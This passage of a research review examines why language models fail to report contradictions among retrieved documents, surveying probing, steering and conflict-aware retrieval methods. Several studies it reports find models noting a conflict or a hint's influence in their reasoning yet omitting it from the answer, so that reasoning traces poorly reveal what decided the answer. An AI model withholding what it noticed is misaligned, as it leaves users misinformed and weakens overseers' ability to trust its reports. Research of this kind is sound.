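Kurfalı and Östling proposed three causes to test, all of which concern how the model processes the documents. A fourth is that the model still has the information when it starts to reply, but leaves it out because its training or the requested format favours one short answer. Each cause should leave different evidence:

- If the model never represents the conflict, nothing in its internal activity should indicate that the two Cinderfax articles disagree.
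- If it represents the conflict and then loses it, a signal should appear partway through processing and fade before the reply.
- If another feature overrides the conflict, such as repetition or position, the signal should persist while that feature determines the answer. Giving the neglected document more weight inside the model should then change the result.
- If the conflict is available but not disclosed, the signal should last until the reply begins. The model might mention the conflict in its reasoning, and a different request might be enough to bring it out.

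Several causes can operate at once. A model might choose John Delcroft because his article came first, and leave out John Ashwren because the user asked for one name. The third cause better explains which name a model chooses than why it doesn't mention the conflict, since even a model that strongly favors the first article could add that another one contradicts it.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a conflict that exists in the input from one that takes effect as the model generates a particular token. The second kind occurs at very few tokens in long reasoning, so a researcher who examines the model at other tokens could miss it.

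### What a probe can show

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether it contains a contradiction. A linear probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

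where *h* is the activation, and *w* and *b* are values fitted to labelled examples. The researchers then test the probe on new texts. If it does well, the information is "linearly accessible", as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) puts it.

A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen contradictory text a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

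A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the model's later layers may ignore what the probe picks up. The probe may also rely on something simpler than the conflict. Articles that name both Delcroft and Ashwren contain two surnames, while consistent articles contain only one. A probe could tell them apart by the number of surnames, even if the model didn't represent the two names as answers to the same question.

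Probes also need controls because they can learn patterns that the language model hasn't learned. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes research in which probes could exploit information even in untrained models. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) notes that a probe's accuracy partly reflects how well the probe can fit the data.

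To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, they corrupt the input, restore the original activation at one layer and position, and measure how much of the original output returns. In steering, they add a chosen set of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs.

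Models can fail to use information that a probe easily finds in their internal activations. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Probes at the best layer located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered incorrectly. The best probes were also more accurate than the models' answers when the context held 30 documents and only one contained the answer. None of these documents contradicted each other, so the results show that models can fail to use information they encode, but not that this failure explains why models leave contradictions unreported.

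### Probes on conflicting evidence

Yang and colleagues applied probes to conflicting evidence. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 samples of six types. Depending on the type, samples average two to six pieces of evidence. About 70% of the samples keep the material from older datasets. For the rest, the researchers used GPT-5 to help write conflicting evidence or add dates.

Some of the six types are not contradictions in the sense used here. The "ambiguity" samples describe different people or things with the same name, and the statements in the "temporal" samples were each true at a different time. The "misinformation" samples, in which some of the evidence is false, are closest to the Cinderfax articles.

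The researchers made a consistent version of each sample and trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish it from the original. For most conflict types, the AUC rose above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. The signal appeared earliest for temporal and ambiguity conflicts, and later for misinformation and for conflicts that emerge only after combining several statements. The larger GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

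Yang and colleagues call this "latent awareness", but the probes can't establish that much. The team made the consistent versions mainly by removing evidence. For misinformation, for example, they kept only the correct pieces. The conflicting version is therefore usually longer, and a probe could do well by detecting length or the number of documents. A better comparison would use the same number of documents in both versions, with the documents agreeing in one and conflicting in the other.

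*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) similarly reports that a model's activations formed two distinct clusters, depending on whether the knowledge it received was aligned or conflicting. The clusters show that the activations contain information about whether the knowledge conflicts, but not that the model uses it.

The probe results weakly support the idea that models represent a conflict and then stop representing it. For differences of opinion, the signal peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model reconciling the viewpoints. They did not report the same decline for misinformation, so there is little reason to assume it happens when two articles name different vocalists.

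### The pull of the first document

Yang and colleagues also examined how models weigh the conflicting pieces. They ran the model on each piece separately and averaged the resulting activations to get a neutral centre, *μ*. If the model gave every piece equal weight, its activation for all the pieces together, *c*, should lie close to *μ*. Instead, *c* was shifted towards the activation for the first piece at every layer.

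The outputs showed the same preference for the first piece of evidence. The researchers estimated how much each piece contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's summaries by measuring how much less likely the summary became without it, averaged over different combinations of the other pieces. The first piece accounted for 69% of the total in ambiguity samples, where an equal share would be roughly a third, and 35% in difference-of-opinion samples, where an equal share would be about 22%. All seven models they tested favoured the first piece, and the preference for whichever piece came first remained when they shuffled the evidence.

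The preference for early evidence conflicts with the Xaltruvia experiment, in which some models strongly favoured later statements. That experiment used much longer texts and asked the models to name one word, so the preference may be specific to short contexts or to summaries.

To correct the shift, the researchers calculated the average direction from *c* to *μ* using a fifth of the samples, then added it to the model's activations on the remaining samples. They compared this with context-aware steering, an existing method that makes a model rely more on the supplied text as a whole. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B reached the right conclusion.

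| Type of conflict | No steering | Context-aware steering | Steering towards the neutral centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires combining statements | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Temporal | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |

The researchers regard the improvement as causal evidence that the preference for early evidence originates in the model's internal representations. But context-aware steering, which doesn't target that preference, produced 54% to 79% of each gain. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model simply attending more to the documents.

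Steering also made Llama's summaries more balanced for all three types of conflict that called for a summary. The results for GPT-OSS-20B were less consistent. Its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose by only 0.9 points, and its summaries became slightly less balanced when sources gave compatible answers at different levels of detail. These scores measure accuracy and how evenly the summaries use the evidence, so they don't show whether steering made either model more likely to tell the user about a conflict.

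### From two documents to one answer

Assefa and Cho studied disclosure directly and separately from the choice of source. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one case, they asked when the first Pokémon game came out, and the documents gave 1996 and 1989.

They began with the choice of source. They sorted the model's answers by which document each one followed, and averaged the activations in each group. The difference between the two averages gives a source-choice direction,

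*v* = (*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) / ‖*μ*₂ − *μ*₁‖,

where *μ*₁ is the average for answers from document 1 and *μ*₂ the average for answers from document 2. The denominator scales the direction to length one. For a new answer, the score is how far its activation lies along *v*, and a higher score points to document 2.

The direction worked best at layer 13 of 24, where its AUROC was 0.994 on questions the researchers had not used to calculate it. This means that if one answer follows document 1 and another follows document 2, the scores rank them correctly 99.4% of the time. The direction worked about equally well when the researchers swapped the order of the documents.

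This prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because the score comes from the tokens in which the model states its answer, when it is already writing "1996" or "1989". Scores taken at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply were much less accurate. A follow-up test on 30 questions suggested that a preference for one answer emerges earlier, around layer 4 or 5.

Steering the activations along this direction gives stronger evidence that the model uses it. Without steering, the model followed document 2 in 51.5% of 200 test cases. Pushing its activations towards document 2 raised that share to 74.7% of the cases with a clear choice, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them equally hard in a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

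The effect was much weaker in another small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. Steering changed the chosen source in 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

Assefa and Cho also included controls that Yang and colleagues' probes lack. They compared contradictory pairs of documents with identical pairs, paraphrased pairs and single documents. The neurons that feed the source-choice direction responded more strongly to the contradictory pairs, and the difference remained for questions the model could not answer from memory, so neither the amount of text nor a conflict with memory is likely to explain it.

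This is good evidence that the model processes contradictory documents differently from ones that agree. But the difference may reflect competition between two possible answers rather than a representation that the documents disagree. A model could select 1989 over 1996 in much the same way that it selects one word over another, without representing any disagreement that it could report.

### The weaker signal for disclosure

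When Assefa and Cho told the model to point out any conflict, it did so in 529 replies, the 35.3% mentioned earlier. It took no side in 336 of these and favoured one answer in the other 193. The failures include 181 replies that appeared to be cut off. Without them, the rate would be about 40%.

The researchers then looked for a disclosure direction in the same way, by comparing activations from replies that mentioned the conflict with activations from one-sided replies. The best one, at layer 17 and the last position before the reply begins, had an AUROC of 0.767, or 0.855 when they counted only replies that took no side. The model's activations before it writes anything therefore partly predict whether it will disclose the conflict, but far less reliably than the layer-13 direction identifies the source of an answer.

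They tested steering on 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction and could not answer the question from memory. Adding the layer-17 direction made the model acknowledge the conflict in 20 cases, or 29 at a higher strength. The best result was 46 cases, which required a second direction at layer 23 to keep the model from falling back on one answer. The model took no side in 27 of those 46. The reply was still one-sided in 56 of the 109 cases.

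In the Pokémon example, the model answered "1989" without steering. With steering, it wrote that document 1 gives 1996 and document 2 gives 1989. The steering direction doesn't contain those dates, so the model must still have had access to both when it was about to give only one. This supports the fourth cause, at least for some of the failures.

The figure of 46 cases comes from the best of several settings, so it might be lower on a new set of questions. Steering could also make a model report conflicts that don't exist. Testing it on documents that agree would show how often that happens.

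Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are separate internal states. The two occur in different layers and at different times, which supports this conclusion, and Gemma showed a similar separation. But they steered disclosure only in Qwen, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may handle conflicts differently.

### Conflicts in the reasoning but not in the answer

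Researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, but they can often read their reasoning traces. Luo and colleagues gave five models questions with documents that contradicted the correct answers, then compared the models' traces with their responses. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest. The study included only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

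About a third of the responses in the multiple-choice test flagged the conflict, but the models differed in where they mentioned it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the short justification they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it more often in the justification.

The results for the first three models are what one would expect if a model notices a conflict and then leaves it out, even though there was room in the justification to mention it. Claude's traces often omitted conflicts that its answers mentioned, so the absence of a conflict from a trace doesn't show that the model missed it.

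Luo and colleagues found that models failed mainly through "silent adoption", in which a model follows the document without flagging any conflict. In these cases, the model never wrote the conflict down. Luo and colleagues describe this as the model never registering the conflict, which their evidence doesn't show. Less often, and most visibly in Gemini and Qwen, the model flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway.

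In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This suggests that models often notice a memory conflict because a claim looks suspicious, a clue missing from the Cinderfax sentences.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions containing hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint had influenced a model, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in its answer only 28.6%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But the figures come from a keyword search, and reasoning traces are usually much longer than answers, so a keyword has more chances to appear in them.

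Even a trace that discusses a conflict may not reveal why the model chose one side. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. Once phrases such as "the document says" were removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs with the same answer (0.817). Unrelated questions scored 0.140.

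In one pair of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, both reasoning traces correctly identified Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and teaches guitar. Yet one response partly accepted a document's claim that he is a politician, and the other rejected it. The example shows why a plausible explanation in a trace is weak evidence of what decided the answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, but the differences between models are uncertain because there were so few pairs per model.

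### Whether training rewards a single answer

If models leave out conflicts they have noticed, their training may be part of the reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess when they are uncertain because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

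To apply the argument to the Cinderfax question, suppose that a test accepts only one of the two names and the model has no reason to prefer either. Naming one scores half a point on average, while replying that the sources disagree scores nothing. A developer who selects models by their scores would favour a model that picks a name.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question that a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

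*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and choosing between two equally likely names would lose four points on average.

Their argument is about uncertainty in general. They note that it also holds for models with search, because the tests still reward a guess when the search doesn't settle the question. Applying it to contradictory documents is an inference, and it doesn't fully explain why a model would leave out the conflicting name. The tests reward a model for committing to one name, but they don't always penalise it for mentioning the other. If the expected answer is Delcroft, a lenient grader could give full marks to "John Delcroft, although another article names John Ashwren".

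Human preferences might explain the rest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how the reward model, which scores answers during training, inherits that preference. This too is about uncertainty in general, not conflicting information specifically. A direct test would give the same model the Cinderfax articles before and after training with the reward model, and compare how often it names both people.

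### How well each explanation fits

The Cinderfax experiment includes two comparisons in which only one thing changed. In one, removing the names-only instruction made GPT-5.2 give both names far more often. Since the articles stayed the same, this result best fits the fourth cause, although writing longer replies may itself have helped the model compare the names.

When the text grew longer and the open prompt stayed the same, GPT-5-nano almost stopped giving both names, even though it could usually still find them. A preference for short answers can't explain the drop, because the model's training and the answer format were identical at both lengths. The longer text must have made the model less likely to connect the two sentences, or weakened the influence of one of them.

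In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models reported more conflicts when the neglected source received more attention. This shows that giving a source too little weight can keep a model from reporting a conflict, as well as lead it to answer from the other source. It is unknown whether this also happens when two English articles conflict in a long text.

The idea that models represent a conflict and then lose it has the least support. Apart from the decline that Yang and colleagues saw for differences of opinion, the closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who probed for a document's location rather than for a contradiction. When the needed document was in the middle of the context, their probes located it less accurately in the last layers than in the layers where accuracy peaked.

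Assefa and Cho found differences between contradictory and agreeing documents, which makes it hard to argue that models generally fail because they never represent conflicts. That explanation could still be true of many individual failures, especially in long texts.

One model's internals may also be a poor guide to another's. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 tiny models on an artificial language in which a text repeats an old value several times and then gives a new value once. The right answer is the new value, which a model can find by choosing either the latest value or the rarest. All 75 were at least 99.9% accurate. Liao and Liang then edited the texts so that the two rules gave different answers.

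Models that differed only in the random numbers used in training often reacted in opposite ways. In one setting, the edit's effect matched the "rarest" rule's prediction in 10% of texts for one model, 48% for the second and 98% for the third. If identical training data can produce such different rules, the layers and directions found in one version of Qwen may not carry over to GPT-5.2.

None of these studies probed models on texts near 25,000 words. ContextConflict samples contain a few pieces of evidence, and Assefa and Cho used two documents at a time. Lu and colleagues used the most documents, up to 50, but each was a single paragraph, and the paragraphs would have to average 500 words for the total to reach 25,000. How length affects a model's internal representation of a contradiction is therefore an open question.

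The Cinderfax haystacks would suit such a study because they come in several lengths and in versions that agree and disagree. A researcher could train a probe on the short haystacks, using an open model such as Gemma-3-27B, and test it on the long ones. The study would also need haystacks in which two names answer different questions, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a second name. In June 2026, Kurfalı and Östling listed layer-by-layer probing and activation patching among their plans.

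## Attempts to make models report contradictions

The easiest way to make a model report more contradictions is to ask for them in the prompt. Researchers have also built systems that compare the sources before answering, trained models on examples of conflicts, and used small classifiers to predict why sources disagree. Most of these methods are designed to improve the answer, and few of the studies measure how often the user learns of the disagreement. The tests with conflicting sources seem to have used a few thousand words at most, so it is unclear how well any of the methods would work on documents of 25,000 words.

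### Asking for conflicts in the prompt

GPT-5.2 disclosed conflicts far more often when Östling and Kurfalı removed the names-only sentence, and explicitly asking for conflicts can increase disclosure further. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions about climate and health, with passages that support and refute the same claim. For a question about how much warming greenhouse gases cause, the answers include 0.45°C and 0.8°C.

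With a plain prompt, the models reported between 38% and 68% of the conflicts between answers. They reported clearly more when the prompt told them to point out any conflicts. Even the plain-prompt rates are far above those in the Cinderfax experiment, perhaps because many of the questions concern public controversies, which models may be more likely to treat as disputed.

The extra reports can include false ones. While building their dataset, the researchers noticed that even the best models often marked conflicts where none existed. A vaguer request, such as the instruction in *ConflictScore* (2026) to hedge and consider all perspectives, could plausibly lead to more false reports.

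### When a cautious prompt hides facts

Many developers tell models not to make anything up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the drawbacks of this instruction. They hid invented facts in text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked four models 30 questions about each version. The cautious prompt added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up."

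The table shows averages over all text lengths. "Facts found" covers facts the text states outright, and "no invention" is the share of answers that contained nothing made up.

| Model | Facts found, standard prompt | Facts found, cautious prompt | No invention, standard prompt | No invention, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
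| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

Greater caution substantially reduced performance only in GPT-5-mini. At the model's maximum length of 272,000 tokens, the instruction lowered the share of facts GPT-5-mini found from 89% to 72%, and the share of correct inferences from 88% to 68%. DeepSeek became more careful with almost no loss of performance, and the other two models hardly changed.

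GPT-5-mini's worst results came when the text filled more than 60% of its limit, which is about five times the length of the longest Cinderfax haystacks. The loss in performance is therefore probably much smaller at 25,000 words. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also report that GPT-5-mini found none of ten facts clustered near the middle of a full-length text when given the cautious prompt. But the model answered all the questions in one reply, so this result is closer to one observation than to ten.

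None of the hidden facts contradicted each other. Still, a reply of "not mentioned" would leave the reader as unaware of a contradiction as a reply that gives a single name, so developers who want a model to report conflicts should ask for that specifically instead of asking it to be cautious.

### Comparing the sources before answering

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, describe a system that looks for conflicts before it writes an answer. Suppose that a user asks how much vitamin D to take. The search returns a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 IU (international units) and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800 IU. The system then works as follows:

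1. An encoder turns each guideline, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small classifier compares the two lists. It estimates whether the guidelines conflict and whether the conflict is about facts, time or opinion.
3. If the classifier is less than 70% confident about whether there is a conflict, a language model makes the judgement instead.
4. The system applies a rule for that type of conflict. This one is about time, so the newer guideline comes first. For a conflict of opinion, the system would keep every view, and for a conflict of facts it would pick the most credible source.
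5. GPT-4o-mini writes the answer and adds a note about the conflict, the sources and a statement of confidence. A good answer would be "600 to 800 IU according to the 2020 guideline, up from 400 IU in 2010".

ConflictRAG raised the share of correct answers from 53.4% to 71.4% on 500 questions, most of which had planted conflicts. A much simpler system, a single prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to find, classify and resolve conflicts, achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 65.3%.

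The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time. Without the note about the conflict, correctness fell by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A system can therefore get nearly all the accuracy benefit while telling the user very little. Another language model assigns the transparency rating, and a system that always prints a note is almost bound to do well on it.

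ConflictRAG's rule for factual conflicts would suit the Cinderfax articles badly. It scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ. With two documents, the weight of a criterion is proportional to

1 + (*p* ln *p* + *q* ln *q*) / ln 2,

where *p* and *q* are the documents' shares of their combined score. If they tie, *p* and *q* are both one half and the weight is zero. Two articles from the same news site might tie on everything except a slight difference in specificity, which would then decide who sang in the band. The user would still get the note, but next to a winner chosen for a trivial reason.

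*EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires more evidence before choosing between conflicting claims. In its example, a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. The system treats the second as an update only if, as well as a later date, the text describes an event that connects the two doses, such as a revision or a new study. It separately checks whether the support for either dose looks planted.

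The method accepts an explanation only if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and beats the next best by 0.25. Otherwise both doses stay in the context, marked as unresolved, and a final check rejects any answer that picks one without mentioning the conflict. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to enforcing disclosure.

With Qwen2.5-7B, EvoTrustRAG raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 81.4%, barely above the 80.2% that an existing method achieved. Its coverage fell from 100% to 82.7%, which suggests it left about one question in six unanswered. Processing a conflict takes five model calls and just under two seconds.

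*EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses an uncertainty score to choose between a direct answer, an answer that explains any disagreement in the evidence, and no answer. The calculation avoids a flaw in a standard way of combining evidence.

Suppose one Cinderfax article gives Delcroft a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the other does the same for Ashwren. Multiplying the weights gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the contradictory combination, 0.16 for each name and 0.04 for undecided. Dempster's rule, the classical method, discards the 0.64 and rescales the rest. Uncertainty is then 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11, which is lower than the 0.2 for either article alone. EvidentialRAG can instead count the 0.64 as uncertainty, which raises the total to 0.68 and makes a warning more likely.

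On a set of ambiguous questions, the system scored 51.2% on resolving conflicts, compared with 35.2% for an earlier method, and its hallucination rate was 34.8%, compared with 45.3%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a multi-agent method that is better understood as a way to pick the right answers than as a way to report contradictions. Separate copies of the model each answer from a single document. The copies then read a summary of all the answers and may revise their own, for up to three rounds.

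In one example, a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. Two documents correctly give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, and others contain errors, including a false date of 1998. The researchers want the model to give both correct dates and leave out 1998.

The RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions of this kind. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. The debate raised the share of correct answers from 32.6% to 34.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 20.6% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 25% to 28% for GPT-4o-mini. The gains are small for a method that can need about 20 model calls per question. The scoring may also penalise models for reporting a contradiction, since a reply that mentioned 1998 as a disputed date could count as wrong.

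### Training models on conflicts

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models on 862 examples to first judge each document, then name the type of disagreement, and finally answer or refuse. Training made the models much better at deciding when to refuse. Their scores on a 0-to-1 scale combining precision and recall rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. However, these refusals are for questions with too little evidence, not for contradictions.

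The measure closest to disclosure is whether a reply suits the type of disagreement, for example by giving both sides of a dispute. In the main results, scores on this measure rose by about five points on average, but the change was within the margin of error in three of the eight comparisons. The automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on this measure (kappa 0.41).

Training did make the models less dependent on instructions, and they performed about as well with a 40-word prompt as with one of nearly 2,000 words. But their output was about ten times as long as that of models trained on the answers alone.

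*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Transparent Conflict Resolution, a method for handling conflicts between a document and the model's own knowledge. It trains small additions to a model, equal to 0.3% of its parameters, to estimate whether a document is relevant, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model could answer from memory. The model uses these three estimates to guide its answer but does not have to mention them, so the user may not see them. Misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting.

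Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, got a much worse result with the same method. Their data cover correct, incomplete and false contexts, and their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.0 with the method and 27.5 without it. They were comparing it with their own method, but the result is a reason to test any such addition on one's own documents first.

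Their method does put the disagreement in the answer. The model first writes down the relevant information from its training, then states both that information and the context's version, and finally gives one answer or abstains. This raised Llama's score to 35.0. The gains disappear when the model lacks the relevant information, so the method would probably help little with questions about an invented band.

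Of the methods described in earlier sections, fine-tuning on source credibility changed which source a model followed, while activation steering made a small model report more conflicts.

### Predicting why sources disagree

A system that adapts its replies to the type of conflict must first predict that type. In Cattan and colleagues' study, using predicted types raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of suitable replies by 9 percentage points, less than half the gain from using the true types.

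Khatri and colleagues tested whether cheaper models could make this prediction. They tried 11 "decision models" on 406 search queries. These models return a probability for each of several fixed options instead of writing text.

| Predictor | Correct type | Cost per 1,000 queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 decision models | 50% to 67% | $0 to $0.41 | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | $1.66 | 1.6 seconds |
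| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | $3.65 | 2.2 seconds |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, the types predicted by ten of the 11 decision models worked about as well as the types it predicted itself. It is less clear whether predicted types help at all. In one automatic judge's ratings, Gemini's own predictions raised the share of suitable replies from 87.9% to 91.6%. In another's, the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, which could be due to chance.

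The predictions can also depend on the order of the search results, which is irrelevant. Shuffling the results changed the predicted type for 5% to 42% of queries, depending on the decision model.

### Whether more reasoning helps

The most direct test of whether reasoning increases disclosure would be to ask one model an ordinary question about contradictory documents, at low and high reasoning effort, and count how often it mentions the contradiction. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

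The most closely related results show little benefit from reasoning. In Cattan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to about 66% of queries without reasoning. With reasoning, the average of its scores for each type of conflict was about 68%. Khatri and colleagues found that more reasoning slightly lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy at naming the type of conflict, from 70.0% to 66.7%.

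Reasoning seems to help models choose the right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. In 38.4% of the cases where reasoning gave a better result, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, the same model with reasoning still scored only 55 to 63 when a text and a database of linked facts conflicted, compared with 84 when they agreed. Both studies measure accuracy, not whether the model reports the conflict. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can note a conflict in its reasoning and still leave it out of its answer.

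### False alarms on consistent documents

False warnings about conflicts waste users' time and may lead them to ignore the system's warnings. Two of the studies give rates that can be compared. The last column shows what share of warnings would be right if one case in ten contained a conflict.

| System | Flagged when a source was wrong | Flagged when nothing was wrong | Right warnings at one in ten |
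|---|---|---|---|
| Pham Van and Tran's method, Qwen3.5-35B | 76.9% | 12.7% | 40% |
| Pham Van and Tran's method, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 14.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, naming the type | 71.9% | 25.0% | 24% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, naming the type | 70.8% | 24.0% | 25% |

The results in the last two rows somewhat overstate the problem because they include every label other than "no conflict", even "complementary information". The results in the first two rows concern memory conflicts, so they may not apply to documents that contradict each other.

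Wang, Li and colleagues' headline results don't include a false alarm rate per question, but their other figures allow an estimate. ConflictRAG's detector has a precision of 92.1%, a recall of 85.6% and an accuracy of 90.8%. If all three apply to pairs of passages, it wrongly flags about 5.4% of the pairs that agree. Five passages make ten pairs, so the chance of at least one false alarm when all five agree would be

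1 − (1 − 0.054)¹⁰ ≈ 43%,

if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain questions, which would lower this figure, but a detector that is right about nine pairs in ten could still raise many unnecessary warnings.

### Short passages and long texts

The table compares how much text researchers used to test the main methods, and what each method does with a conflict.

| Method | Text per question | What happens to a conflict |
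|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for conflicts | About 1,400 words | The model tells the user |
| ConflictRAG | 5 passages | Usually picks a winner and adds a note |
| EvoTrustRAG | 10 passages | Explains it or marks it as unresolved |
| Multi-agent debate | About 550 words at most | Keeps valid answers and drops false ones |
| Training on reasoning traces | About 5 documents | Depends on the type of conflict |
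| Conflict-type classifiers | About 3,500 words | Helps choose the form of the answer |
| Cautious prompt | Up to 1 million tokens | Not tested |

Only the cautious prompt has been tested on long texts, and those texts contained no planted contradictions. GPT-5-nano's disclosures nearly disappeared as text length increased from 1,000 to 25,000 words, so success on a few passages is weak evidence that a method would work on a long report.

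Systems that read one or two documents at a time might do better, because no single step has to handle the whole text. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of documents. The longest Cinderfax haystacks contain up to 34 articles, which make 561 pairs. At ConflictRAG's average cost per pair, checking them all would cost about $1.44 per question, and a 5.4% error rate would produce about 30 false alarms if all the articles agreed. Unrelated articles should be easier to tell apart, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice.

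ConflictRAG avoids this problem by retrieving only five passages, but it can report a conflict only if both sides are among the five. EvoTrustRAG extracts facts from each passage and compares only those about the same property of the same thing, which should scale better to long documents.

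## How far answers drawn from retrieved documents can be relied on

An answer can cite a real source and get a perfect score for factual support while leaving out another source that contradicts it. Nobody has measured how often such answers are wrong. A rough calculation from published experiments suggests a rate of less than 1% of answers for a fairly consistent collection such as Wikipedia, and 5% to 12% for web search. Some conflicts never reach the model, because the search step passes on only one side.

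### What citations and factuality scores check

A citation doesn't show whether other sources disagree, and sometimes the cited source doesn't support the claim. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

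Frequent citation does not show that a chatbot is accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's news. GPT-5 cited a web page in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a modest link between citation frequency and accuracy.

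Developers often want to check answers automatically. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a response into short factual claims and calculates the share that a body of reference text supports. SAFE, a later method, does something similar with search results. *ConflictScore* points out that both methods treat all the documents as a single source, so a claim can count as supported if just one document supports it.

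"John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax" would therefore get full marks, and so would the same sentence about John Ashwren. A developer comparing two systems with such a score could see no difference between one that reports contradictions and one that omits them all.

### Scoring contested claims

The researchers behind *ConflictScore* propose a measure that keeps the documents apart. A language model splits the response into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is

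contested claims / all claims,

and lower is better. In the researchers' own example, every one of six claims has a supporting document, so FActScore would give the response a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the six, so the new score is 4/6, or 0.67.

A second score measures how evenly the documents divide. For each claim, it takes

contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

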